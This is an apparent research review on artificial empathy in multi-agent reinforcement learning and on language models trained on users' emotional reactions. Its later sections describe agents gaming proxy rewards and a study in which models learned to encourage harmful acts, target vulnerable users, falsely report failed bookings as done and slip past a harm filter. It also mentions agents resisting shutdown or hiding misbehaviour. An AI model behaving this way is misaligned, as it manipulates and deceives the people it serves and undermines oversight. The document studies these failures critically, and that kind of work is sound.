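The second term estimates what the agent would earn if it were the partner. The agent also learns a hostile policy by subtracting this term instead of adding it. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much worse off the partner's actions leave it than a cooperative partner's would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent follows the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and returns to cooperation. For example, if each defection leaves the agent 3 points worse off and the threshold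 is 5, it retaliates after two defections.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector earns 4 points instead of 5, and the other payoffs are the same. Without the hostile policy, the empathic agent averaged 0.7 points, while the selfish learner averaged 3.7. With the policy, the selfish learner found that cooperating earned it more points, and the two agents averaged a combined 5.99 of a possible 6, even when both were learning from scratch. Two selfish learners earned a combined 2.

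Retaliation worked less well in the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player bids a number from 2 to 10 and the lower bidder gains 2 points at the other's expense. When both agents learned from scratch, they earned 16.8 of a possible 20 points, compared with 14 for two selfish learners, but this difference is no larger than the uncertainties of 3 to 4 points.

Switching also had no clear benefit in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Clean Up. Two selfish learners earned a combined 14 ± 5 points. The combined score was 18 ± 5 when a selfish learner played with an agent that always cooperated, and 16 ± 2 when it played with the switching agent. These ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with about 31,000 by the agent without a hostile policy. Each zap could remove the other player for five rounds. The switching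 agent's partner cleaned somewhat more, but a player can't clean after being zapped until it returns.

The hostile policy gives the partner's welfare a negative weight, which goes further than withdrawing concern. Albarracin and colleagues tried negative weights in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is the only way to do harm, and found behaviour almost identical to selfishness. A spiteful agent has more ways to do harm in a game that includes a weapon.

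### How LASE decides what to give

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a gentler method. Its agents, called LASE, give part of their own reward to others. The giver loses whatever it gives, so gifts do not change the group's total reward at that moment. The size of each gift depends on how much the recipient's latest action helped the giver.

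A LASE agent first estimates what a co-player sees. One network takes the agent's own observation and the co-player's identity and produces an imagined observation. A second network, which has learned to choose actions for the agent's own benefit, uses the imagined observation to predict the co-player's action. Training adjusts the first network so that this prediction matches what the co-player really does. A smaller part of the loss keeps the imagined observation close to the agent's own. The imagined observation resembles EMOTE's redrawn scenes, but LASE uses it only to predict actions.

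The agent then compares what happened with what it had expected. A third network estimates the agent's future reward, Q, from its observation and everyone's actions. Holding the other agents' actions fixed, the program replaces the co-player's action with each possible alternative and averages the resulting values, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This average is the counterfactual baseline. The share of reward that agent i gives to agent j is

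w_ij = (Q_actual − Q_expected) / ((N − 1) × (Q_best − Q_worst))

N is the number of agents, and Q_best and Q_worst are the values if agent j had taken the most and the least useful action for agent i. The program sets negative results to 0.

In an invented example with four agents in Clean Up, an agent values its prospects at 6 if a co-player cleans, 3 if the co-player waits and 2 if the co-player takes an apple. It predicts these actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the expected value is 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 3. If the co-player cleans, it receives a share of (6 − 3)/(3 × 4) = 0.25 of what the agent earns in that same step, so it benefits only if the agent is eating at that moment. If the co-player waits or takes an apple, it receives nothing.

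Each agent then learns its policy from the reward it keeps plus the gifts it receives. This objective does not measure how well the other agents are doing. The formula sets the gifts, so the agents do not choose them.

### What LASE achieved

Kong and colleagues first tested LASE in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for a lone defector and −0.2 for the player who cooperated. Two LASE agents learned to cooperate with a probability of about 0.93, while two selfish learners learned to defect.

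The gifts reward unexpected cooperation, so cooperation does not become certain. In this game, an agent gives a cooperating partner a share of 1 − p, where p is the probability with which it expected the partner to cooperate, so a partner that it fully expects to cooperate gets nothing. If predictions are accurate, a partner that cooperates with probability p receives an average share of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a partner that cooperates half the time and 0.09 for one that cooperates 90 per cent of the time. Kong and colleagues' simplified learning equations settle where these incentives balance, at a cooperation rate of 1/1.2, or 0.83. The trained agents cooperated somewhat more often.

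The other tests used four games in which agents move around a grid. In the two-player coin game, an agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking one of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. The other three games, Clean Up, a snowdrift game with six drifts, and a stag hunt, have four players each. In the stag hunt, an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point or join others to catch a stag and divide 10. LASE came close to the maximum total of 20 in the stag hunt and 120 in the snowdrift game. It also avoided the collapse into general defection in the coin game and Clean Up, but agents trained directly on the group's total reward did better in both.

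Kong and colleagues ran larger, eight-agent versions of two games. The table compares LASE with a selfish learner, inequity aversion, LIO (in which agents learn to give each other incentives), and a method that rewards agents for influencing others' actions. The equality score comes from the four-player Clean Up and is 1 when everyone earns the same reward.

| Agents | Clean Up, eight agents, total | Snowdrift, eight agents, total | Clean Up, four agents, equality |
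|---|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 | 0.802 |
| Inequity aversion | 20.8 | 227.8 | 0.708 |
| Social influence | 3.5 | 207.5 | 0.892 |
| LIO | 1.3 | 20.3 | 0.545 |
| Selfish | 0.1 | 135.0 | 0.824 |

LASE had a large lead in Clean Up and a small one in the snowdrift game. The high equality of the selfish and social-influence agents in Clean Up is not very informative, because their rewards were all very small. The agents trained on the group's total scored 0.496 for equality because some of them did work that earned them no reward. In the LASE run that Kong and colleagues describe in detail, one agent did all the cleaning but received the largest gifts, which reduced the gap between its reward and the others'.

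Perspective-taking contributed less than the paper's emphasis on empathy would suggest. Kong and colleagues replaced it with the assumption that co-players act at random, and reported that speed and performance suffered only slightly. The main effect was on gifts, which were 11 to 35 per cent smaller with perspective-taking. Equality in Clean Up was also higher with it, at 0.802 compared with 0.685.

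### Does LASE stop giving to defectors?

In one test, a LASE agent played Clean Up with three co-players that followed fixed rules. One always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. LASE gave the largest share to the cleaner and the smallest to the apple-eater, so it could tell them apart by their actions.

LASE's gifts to the cleaner are slightly puzzling, since an agent that always cleans should be easy to predict and the formula gives nothing for expected help. The predictions probably stayed imperfect because they come from a network trained to pursue the agent's own reward, which would rarely choose to clean. If so, LASE kept rewarding the cleaner because it never fully learned to expect the cleaning, and a more accurate model of others would have made it less generous.

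A second test placed one LASE agent among three selfish learners. Four selfish learners in this game earn almost nothing. With LASE in the group, one of the selfish agents began to clean in return for gifts, and the other three, including LASE, collected apples. When Kong and colleagues replaced LASE with an agent trained on the group's total reward, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning and got no apples. This is the best evidence that LASE protects itself, because it avoided the unrewarded work by giving gifts to another agent that did it.

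But LASE was always less exposed than an agent with a fixed λ. Its objective contains no concern for others that would make it clean for a defector's benefit, so it can lose only the share of its reward that it gives away. In the experiment with fixed co-players, this share shrank when a co-player was useless to LASE. The experiment didn't test LASE against a partner that learned to exploit the formula, for instance by defecting often enough to keep its cooperation surprising. Morri and colleagues later studied a similar question but did not include LASE among the methods they compared.

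### Empathy or reciprocity?

Kong and colleagues call their method a model of empathy, and cite research showing that people's empathic responses depend on how fairly the other person has behaved. Unfair behaviour can weaken a person's response to another's pain, but LASE has no such response to begin with. It takes the co-player's perspective to predict an action, then values that action only by how much it benefits LASE. A hungry co-player and a well-fed one receive the same gift if they do the same useful thing. By the definitions in the first section, LASE uses a limited form of cognitive empathy to decide how much to give, but it has no empathic concern.

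A method that its designers openly call reciprocity works in almost the same way. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, describe agents called Reciprocators, which use the same kind of counterfactual comparison to measure how much each agent's action changed the other's prospects. A Reciprocator keeps a balance, which rises when the partner helps it and falls when it helps the partner. It then earns an extra reward:

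extra reward = balance × effect of its own action on the partner

The Reciprocator gets extra reward for helping a partner that has done more for it than it has done for the partner, and for harming a partner that has done less. LASE, by contrast, never punishes. It also needs to see only its own rewards, whereas Zhou and colleagues assume that agents can see everyone's.

Reciprocators resist exploitation well. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with negative payoffs, two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each. A Reciprocator and a selfish learner averaged −1.03 and −1.06, because the selfish learner learned to cooperate. Zhou and colleagues also tested MFOS, a method trained against many simulated opponents to steer how they learn. Against a selfish learner, MFOS earned −0.65 and its opponent earned −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, MFOS earned −0.98 and the Reciprocator earned −1.06. *Learning Reciprocity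 in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier learning algorithm based on reciprocity, which also led selfish agents towards better outcomes for the group in games with two and five players.

Like LASE, Reciprocators have difficulty with predictable partners. Once a selfish learner cooperates consistently, its actions no longer differ from the baseline, so they stop adding to the balance. In one run, the Reciprocator then drifted into exploiting its partner until the partner began to defect and the cycle started again. A partner can also manipulate a baseline that adjusts quickly, by behaving badly for a while to lower expectations and then getting credit for ordinary behaviour. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by training the baseline on many past episodes.

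What makes an agent more or less generous matters more than the name of its method. The agent's reward for helping depends on the partner's need in Yoshida and Man's homeostatic coupling, but on the partner's usefulness in LASE and the Reciprocators. The Prisoner's Dilemma cannot distinguish these approaches, because both players always have the same power to help and the same need for points. Their rewards for helping differ when one partner needs help and cannot return it.

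### A partner with nothing to give back

LASE can give a co-player with little power to help as large a share as a powerful one. The formula divides by the difference between the co-player's most and least useful actions, so the share depends on how helpful an action is relative to the co-player's other options. If one co-player can improve the agent's prospects by at most 0.1 and another by 10, they receive the same share for taking their best actions, provided those actions are equally unexpected.

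If a partner can't affect the agent at all, its best and worst actions are equally useful to the agent, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. A programmer would probably set the share to 0 in that case. With learned values, small errors would make the best and worst actions appear to differ, and the gifts would depend on those errors. Yoshida and Man's Partner is in this position because it cannot act. A Possessor with a coupled drive feeds it, but a Possessor that followed LASE's rule would have no reason to.

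A Reciprocator could treat such a partner worse than a selfish agent would. If the Reciprocator raises the partner's prospects by 1 and gets nothing back, the balance falls to −1. Another equally helpful action then brings an extra reward of −1, while an equally harmful one brings +1 and returns the balance to zero. The agent is therefore rewarded for harming a partner that cannot return its help. Morri and colleagues' rule has a similar flaw. If a partner cannot clean, its inaction can look like a series of defections, and the agent retaliates even though this cannot change the partner's behavior.

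An agent that earns less can still have more power. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes games in which some agents earn half the usual reward and others one and a half times as much. In its coin game, a high-reward agent loses 3 points when a low-reward agent takes its coin, but a low-reward agent loses only 1 when the reverse happens. The low-reward agent can therefore do its partner more harm, and a reciprocal agent would have good reason to stay on good terms with it. Games like this test fairness between unequal earners, but they don't include a helpless agent.

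Albarracin and colleagues' proposal could avoid part of the problem by adjusting λ to how much the partner seems to care rather than to what it delivers. The agent could then stay concerned for a weak partner that shared the little it had, but not for a strong one that shared nothing. The agent would have to know what its partner was able to do, which isn't a difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperation is always available. A partner that cannot act at all would give no evidence of how much it cares, so the agent's treatment of it would depend on what the designer had it assume about strangers.

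## Does the agent help, or only end its own distress?

A Possessor with a coupled drive feeds a Partner that can never repay it, because the Partner's hunger raises the Possessor's own drive. But if walking away or no longer registering the hunger lowered that drive just as much as feeding the Partner, the Possessor would learn to do whichever took the least effort. It can also be unclear whether people help for another person's sake or to relieve their own distress, and psychologists designed an experiment to distinguish the two.

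### The easy-escape experiment

Someone who watches another person suffer may feel personal distress, which is focused on the observer, or empathic concern for the sufferer. Either can lead them to help. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defends the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic emotion produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's benefit. This opposes psychologists' long-held assumption that people help others ultimately to benefit themselves.

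Batson, Duncan and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). They had 44 female students watch another woman receive electric shocks, then offered each student the chance to take the remaining shocks herself. In each of two experiments, they varied the student's empathy (low or high) and how easily she could stop watching if she refused.

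A student who wants only to end her own discomfort should leave when leaving is easy and help when it is hard. If she wants to spare the other woman, the ease of leaving should make little difference, because the shocks continue after she leaves. The results favoured altruism. Students with low empathy tended to help only when they would otherwise have to keep watching, whereas those with high empathy often helped even when they could leave. The groups were small, but dozens of later experiments, some by independent researchers, generally supported the hypothesis.

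The test assumes that leaving ends the distress. A student who expects to lie awake thinking about the shocks might help for her own sake even when she could easily leave. Other selfish motives, such as the wish to avoid guilt, could also lead someone to help when leaving is easy.

### Is it selfish to help someone close?

Batson and his colleagues then tested such motives one at a time and collected evidence against explanations based on social disapproval, guilt, shame, sadness and the hope of sharing the other person's joy. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues object that each study ruled out only one motive in one situation. A wish to relieve sadness might have no influence in one experiment and a strong influence in another.

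They also propose another selfish motive. People who take another's perspective may come to see part of themselves in that person, a feeling the researchers call oneness. If your sister stubs her toe, you don't feel the pain in your own, but you may wince because someone who is part of your identity has been hurt. On this view, helping her partly benefits you whether you stay near her or leave, so giving people an easy way to leave would not reveal the motive.

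In their first study, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member had just been evicted. They chose among seven increasingly demanding kinds of help, such as handing over an apartment guide or offering a bed for a few days. They also rated their empathic concern, distress, sadness and oneness. Across three studies, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account.

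This is weaker evidence than the shock experiments, because participants in the first study only said what they would do. They all rated their empathic concern, distress and sadness after choosing how much to help, and someone who has just said they would offer a bed may report feelings consistent with that choice. Oneness was the only rating that some participants gave before choosing, and the researchers found that its timing made no significant difference. Batson and Shaw doubted that self and other ever truly merge "except perhaps in some mystical states", and argued that attachment may even sharpen the distinction between them.

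A coupled agent's merger with its partner is written into its program. Whether we call the Partner's share of the Possessor's drive concern for the Partner or an enlarged self, the Possessor behaves the same. Its behaviour does depend on whether that share follows the Partner's actual condition or only a signal of it, because an agent can sometimes change the signal without changing the condition.

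### Rats that open cages

Rats sometimes free a trapped companion by opening its cage. This also stops any signs of distress that were upsetting the helper and gives it company. The helper might therefore act out of concern, to relieve its own distress, or for company. To separate these motives, an experimenter could give the helper an easy way to escape, as in the shock experiments, or have the freed rat emerge into a separate space.

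In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, a review covering rodents, apes, canids and corvids, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) describe the rats' behaviour as "highly debated". They do not try to settle such cases by identifying a single motive. They regard an attitude of care as one of three components of full empathy in people. Their example is Tom, who learns that his elderly neighbour misses a dish she can no longer cook and makes it for her birthday. They consider this attitude mostly inaccessible in animals because nobody can ask an animal about it.

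They replace it with abilities that experiments can measure. Three of their five dimensions concern what an animal registers about another: its emotional state, its situation, and what it knows or wants. The other two concern how flexibly the animal responds and how well it coordinates with others. Each species then has a profile across the five, instead of simply having or lacking empathy.

A profile can show whether a rat adjusts its help to what its companion needs, but not whether the rat acts to relieve its own distress. The same applies to the rescuer built by Feng and colleagues, which detects another agent's red colour and goes to a switch. Its action responds to the other agent's state, so it meets the review's minimal condition for a candidate case of empathy, but it can help in only one way. With a program, however, researchers can read the reward function and calculate which other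 actions would have brought the same relief.

### What would bring the same relief?

The table applies Yoshida and Man's settings for the row of five cells to a Partner whose energy is −0.6 and whose drive is therefore 0.36. With w = 0.5 and a reward scale of 100, the Possessor can earn 0.5 × 0.36 × 100 = 18 points by removing its share of that drive. The table's figures are calculations, not experimental results, and they leave out discounting and the energy both agents burn in the meantime.

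| What happens | Reward to Possessor | Partner's energy afterwards | Possible in Yoshida and Man's design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gets one meal | 5.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Partner gets six meals | 18 | 0 | Yes |
| Possessor moves out of sight, and an unseen Partner counts as having no need | 18 | −0.6 | No |
| Partner's expression changes to that of a fed agent | 18 | −0.6 | No |
| Decoder starts to read the Partner's expression as 0 | 18 | −0.6 | Not as a learned response to reward |
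| Partner dies and its drive no longer counts | 18 | None | No |

The reward measures only how far the shared drive falls, so every way of removing the drive completely gives the same total reward. Delivering six meals takes about sixty steps, whereas walking out of sight might take one or two. With discounting, leaving would therefore be worth more to the Possessor. The Partner's later death would not change this, because the Possessor gets no reward for keeping the episode going.

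An agent that shares another's distress might end its own by avoiding the other. This would not work in Yoshida and Man's model, because their formula for the drive has no term for distance or visibility. The Partner's hunger counts in full even if the Possessor is at the other end of the row and cannot observe it. In the model of Feng and colleagues, pain neurons respond to the sight of red, so a rescuer that could turn its back would end its pain without opening the passage. Zhao and colleagues' snowdrift game, in which agents share pain through the colours they see, comes closer to allowing avoidance. When each agent could see only a three-by-three area, it could lose sight of the others by moving away, and fully empathic agents cleared fewer drifts. They may have avoided each other or failed to notice each other's distress, and the number of cleared drifts doesn't show which.

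Memory could keep the Possessor from escaping its distress by leaving. Suppose it keeps estimating the Partner's energy after losing sight of it and assumes that the energy falls by the usual 0.003 per step. After 100 steps the estimate drops from −0.6 to −0.9, the estimated drive rises from 0.36 to 0.81, and the Possessor has lost 22.5 points. Like the student who expects to lie awake, it gains nothing by leaving, so it feeds the Partner, though for a selfish reason.

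An agent rewarded for another's expression could improve the expression without meeting the need behind it, as a parent can quieten a hungry baby with a dummy instead of food. In Yoshida and Man's worlds, the Partner's energy determines its expression, and the Possessor has no action that changes one without the other. If the designer added an action that only made the Partner look well fed, the decoder's output would indicate that it was, and the Possessor would earn 18 points for using the action. A reward based on the Partner's true energy would prevent this, but that energy value is available only in a simulator. A system rewarded for how pleased its users seem could similarly make them seem pleased without helping them.

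The Possessor could also get relief if its decoder gradually stopped recognising hunger. Yoshida and Man do not use the reward to train the decoder, so training does not favour readings that bring relief over accurate ones. If they had trained the decoder and the policy together to maximise reward, the easiest solution would have been a decoder that always returned 0.

Two bloggers disagree about whether a learner would keep responding to another's pain without such protection. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy follows naturally from learned reward models and did not have to evolve as a special ability. Steven Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that one's own pain and another's are not very similar situations, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that are partly alike, such as tofu and feta. On his account, a learner that at first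 winced at another's injury would soon find that the injury did it no harm, and would stop wincing.

A reader's comment on Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* offers a reason why the empathic response might last. In the commenter's example, a computer-security expert uses professional knowledge to predict that someone is about to be hurt. The expert's brain could avoid the unpleasant feeling by unlearning that knowledge, but the expert would then lose the income and status it brings. This incentive protects the knowledge better than the feeling, because a learner could keep the ability to predict pain and lose only the link from that prediction to its own reward, unless the designer fixes the link in place.

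An agent penalized for its partner's distress can gain from the partner's death if that distress is then scored as zero. As the Partner starves from −0.6 to −1, the Possessor loses 32 points. If the designer then removed the Partner and set its drive to zero, the Possessor would gain 50, for a net gain of 18, and would never have to feed the Partner again. Yoshida and Man avoid this by ending the episode when either agent fails, so the Possessor loses the 32 points and never gains the 50. Sanyal's version continues after the partner's death, so the programmer has to decide how to score a partner that no longer exists. Keeping its distress at the maximum would remove the incentive. So would rewarding the agent for every step on which the partner is alive and well, because the agent would lose all later rewards if the partner died.

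### An exit for a learning agent

An equivalent of the shock experiment would add a screen to the row of cells and train two types of coupled Possessor, each once with the screen and once without it. The Partner's true energy would always affect the first type, while only a visible expression would affect the second. Without the screen, the two types would look equally kind. With it, the first should still help just as often, but the second should hide behind the screen instead.

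The agents would have to encounter the exit during training. The students knew from the experimenter's instructions whether they could leave, but a Possessor that has never been behind a screen doesn't know that going there brings relief. If researchers added the screen only for a final test, the Possessor might keep feeding the Partner from habit, and researchers would learn little about what it would do after discovering the alternative.

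The result for these two simple designs can be predicted from their reward functions. The test would be more informative for agents whose responses to others developed during training, such as the networks with mirror-like units, because nobody specified what those responses depend on.

### Would a vulnerable machine care?

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and displaying emotion. They expect machines built this way to behave like sociopaths, and conclude that AI needs to be both vulnerable and fully empathic. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist and co-author of the paper, explains in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic machine should plan as if harm to others were happening to itself. Its designers could give it internal variables that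 represent its health, which bad actions would disrupt and good ones would stabilise.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how vulnerability might lead to care. An agent that can be damaged or destroyed has to keep its options open. The paper measures this by empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent's actions can influence the variety of its future states, and which is zero for a dead agent. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so if it expects to depend on them for a long time, restoring their ability to act becomes useful to it. The paper adds that an agent may start to treat others as part of itself if they are reliable and coordinate well with it, which resembles Cialdini and colleagues' oneness.

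The main difficulty is that this makes care depend on usefulness. A partner that breaks its leg becomes less reliable and contributes less, so the agent would have less reason to include it in the self when it most needs help. The claim covers only agents that depend on each other, but a patient in eldercare, one of the intended settings, may have little to offer a robot.

The experiments they cite do not remove this difficulty. They describe Yoshida and Man's result as the most directly relevant to their account of care, but agents in that work helped only once the designers had added the partner's need to the drive. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a loop in which a worsening condition makes it harder for an agent to look after itself. Only their two-dimensional field has such a loop, because an agent with too little energy cannot move there. Either agent can be disabled in this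 way and then depends on the other for food, yet agents without coupling still did not help, so vulnerability and mutual dependence were not enough in that world. The field was a weak test of dependence, though, because accidents happen only while both agents can move, so an agent that leaves its partner stranded cannot have an accident itself.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an "agent-and-pet" simulation, in which an agent seeks the greatest variety of future actions and states. When those states included the pet's, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let the pet move around more. The pet's movement then raised the agent's score directly, much as a fed Partner does in a coupled drive, although they stress that the agent had no explicit objective concerning others. This objective has one advantage over relief from distress, which is that the agent would lose variety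 if the pet disappeared and so would have no reason to remove it.

The 2025 paper acknowledges that a vulnerable agent motivated to persist might also resist being shut down or corrected. It argues that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. The paper offers no experiment to support the second claim. Crable's article warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could lead it to hide its misbehaviour. An AI built to protect its own health would have a stronger reason to hide it.

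### Choosing whom to feel for

People can also reduce shared distress by changing how they see the sufferer. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with innate rewards for social matters as well as for food and warmth. One of these, which he calls sympathy reward, makes the suffering of someone we regard as a friend unpleasant to us. If we regard the person as an enemy, the effect can reverse, and we may enjoy their suffering. In the discussion below the text, he adds that people can partly control which aspects of a person they attend to, and so whether they see a friend or an enemy. They tend to choose whichever view feels better overall.

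If he is right, sympathy can motivate cruelty as well as kindness. Someone who passes a beggar every morning can give money, cross the street, or decide that the man brought it on himself. The last option resembles drift in the decoder, except that the observer still recognises the suffering and changes only its effect on reward. An artificial agent that learned whom to count as a friend could escape distress in the same way if relief could influence that learning. A fixed weight, such as Yoshida and Man's w, prevents this.

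One reader questioned whether the theory can explain compassion for enemies, citing a survey in Afghanistan. Of respondents, 65 per cent said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31 per cent said they would not. Byrnes answered that people may switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two, and that some take pride in being compassionate. The reader replied that he seemed to be "adding more gears" as he went along, which made it hard to tell whether the answers came from one consistent model.

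This objection is serious because a theory that allows such rapid switching can fit either answer to the survey. Byrnes acknowledges the risk of inventing explanations after the fact and describes much of his reply as low-confidence brainstorming. He also doubts that the experiments the reader suggested would settle much, since he could easily explain almost any result.

Researchers could test at least part of the theory in a simulation by letting a coupled agent control where it looks and varying how far it has to carry food to its partner. Looking in any direction would use the same small amount of energy. If relief shapes attention as Byrnes suggests, the agent should look at its partner when food is close by and learn to look away when helping takes more effort.

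## What do language models learn when rewarded for people's emotions?

In Yoshida and Man's worlds, the Partner's expression always matches its hunger. A chatbot can observe only a person's words, and people can feel better while their situation gets worse. Developers first train the large language models behind chatbots to continue text, then to give replies that people like. Some researchers now use a conversation partner's emotion as the reward.

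### A simulated user with a mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The name stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". Because training takes thousands of conversations, a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the person. Each simulated user has a personality, a background story, a purpose for the conversation and a hidden wish. For example, a user might want sincere praise for something they did but never ask for it.

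The user's emotion is a number from 0 to 100. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 works through a list of questions: what the reply was meant to convey, whether it fits the user's purpose and hidden wish, what the user would think, and how the user would feel. It then changes the score by up to 10 points in either direction and writes the user's next message in a matching tone. A user who reaches 100 says goodbye, and one whose score falls too low breaks off the conversation. Otherwise, it ends after at most ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100:

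r = e_T / 100

Suppose a user starts with an emotion score of 50 because her manager took credit for her work. The model tells her to keep better records, which makes her feel unheard and lowers the score by 6. It then acknowledges how unfair this must seem (+9) and praises her patience (+8). The conversation ends at 61, and the model earns a reward of 0.61. That reward does not depend on whether her manager takes credit for her next project too.

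"Verifiable" usually refers to tasks like mathematics, where a program can check an answer against a known solution. Wang and colleagues use the word because each change in the score follows from written reasoning that people can inspect. But the score is DeepSeek-V3's judgement of how a fictional person would feel, so there is no fact about the user to check it against.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 scenarios. They used either PPO, as Mohamed and colleagues did, or GRPO, which runs several conversations (four here) from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With each algorithm, one version had to write down its thoughts before replying and another replied directly. The table gives average emotion scores in 100 new support scenarios and in everyday small talk, along with scores on standard tests of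 other abilities. A conversation counts as a failure if the user's final score is below 10.

| Version | Support, score | Support, failures | Small talk, score | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, thoughts first | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
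| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, thoughts first | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

In the support scenarios, the best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model of the time, which scored 82.4. The best version lost 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.8 in following instructions, and gained 1.3 in coding. It is less clear which algorithm works better, because the paper also reports a score of 77.7 for GRPO with thoughts first.

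DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning what pleases DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the emotion scores agree with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. That evidence came from models that had not been trained to raise the score, and such training could weaken the agreement. A test with real people would show whether the improvement extends to them, but Wang and colleagues used only simulated users and language-model judges.

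### More sympathy than advice

During training, the model praised users more often and showed more of what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy, which includes picking up on unstated wishes and sharing similar experiences. In the best version, deep empathy became more than eight times as common. The model still rarely gave advice or analyzed the user's problem, but its advice was better timed. At first, each piece of advice lowered the user's score by about 4 points, but by the end of training, advice raised the score.

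The shift is odd because half of the 500 training users secretly wanted something more like analysis or advice. Of these, 66 wanted help reflecting on their own behaviour, 66 a critical look at the underlying problem, 60 an explanation of why others had acted as they did, and 58 practical advice.

One reason may be that the simulated users were easy to please. Wang and colleagues note that a user may respond well to general encouragement even if it misses the user's hidden wish. They also built a stricter user, which reveals less and reacts well only when a reply addresses that wish. On the same conversations, the ordinary user's mood improved after 52.4 per cent of replies and the stricter user's after 33.1 per cent. Yet the model learned less when trained with the stricter user. Its best version scored 66.4 rather than 79.2 in the ordinary test, and 44.7 rather than 59.6 when the stricter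 user was the judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. If so, the reward that is easier to learn from is also easier to earn without giving users what they wanted.

Even a reward that perfectly measured how well a reply met the user's hidden wish would sometimes be higher for the wrong reply. Another 66 of the training users believe they did nothing wrong and want the model to agree. Agreeing gives them what they want even if they were at fault, so a model that tactfully pointed out their share of the blame would tend to earn less reward.

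This reward depends entirely on the user's apparent mood, as when λ = 1 in Albarracin and colleagues' formula. The model has no separate reward to give up, so its kindness cannot count as helping in the sense of making a sacrifice for someone else. The training clearly improves cognitive empathy, since the model has to work out what an unfamiliar user wants to hear.

### When approval rewards harm

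Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded a model for user approval in situations where pleasing the user can do harm. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, as if users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. They then used an algorithm called KTO to make the model's replies more like the good examples and less like the bad ones. They repeated the process with each updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

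In the therapy setting, users felt tempted to drink, gamble or steal, and approved of replies that supported the temptation. The model learned to encourage them. In one published example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wants to be told that she may sell medication from the pharmacy to buy more cards. The model calls her plan clever and says it is proud of her, which would probably improve her mood for a short time.

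In a second setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the error. It learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In the other two settings, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky things that users were considering, and to agree with extreme political views. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their experiments are unrealistic. They wanted to find out whether such behaviour can arise, not how common it would be.

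In their most important experiment, they designed only 2 per cent of the therapy users to approve of harmful encouragement. The background notes on these users suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the notes on the rest described independent people. The model learned to encourage harm in the 2 per cent and to give the others appropriate advice. In a further experiment, the only clue to who would approve was whether a user liked red or blue, and the model learned whom to target even faster. When the opening gave no clue, the model had to judge from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

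Harmful behaviour is hard to detect when a model behaves well with 98 per cent of users. After the 2 per cent experiment, the model scored the same as before on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on such tests but did little to prevent the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Another defence used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to discard conversations that it judged harmful. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and more often steered users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

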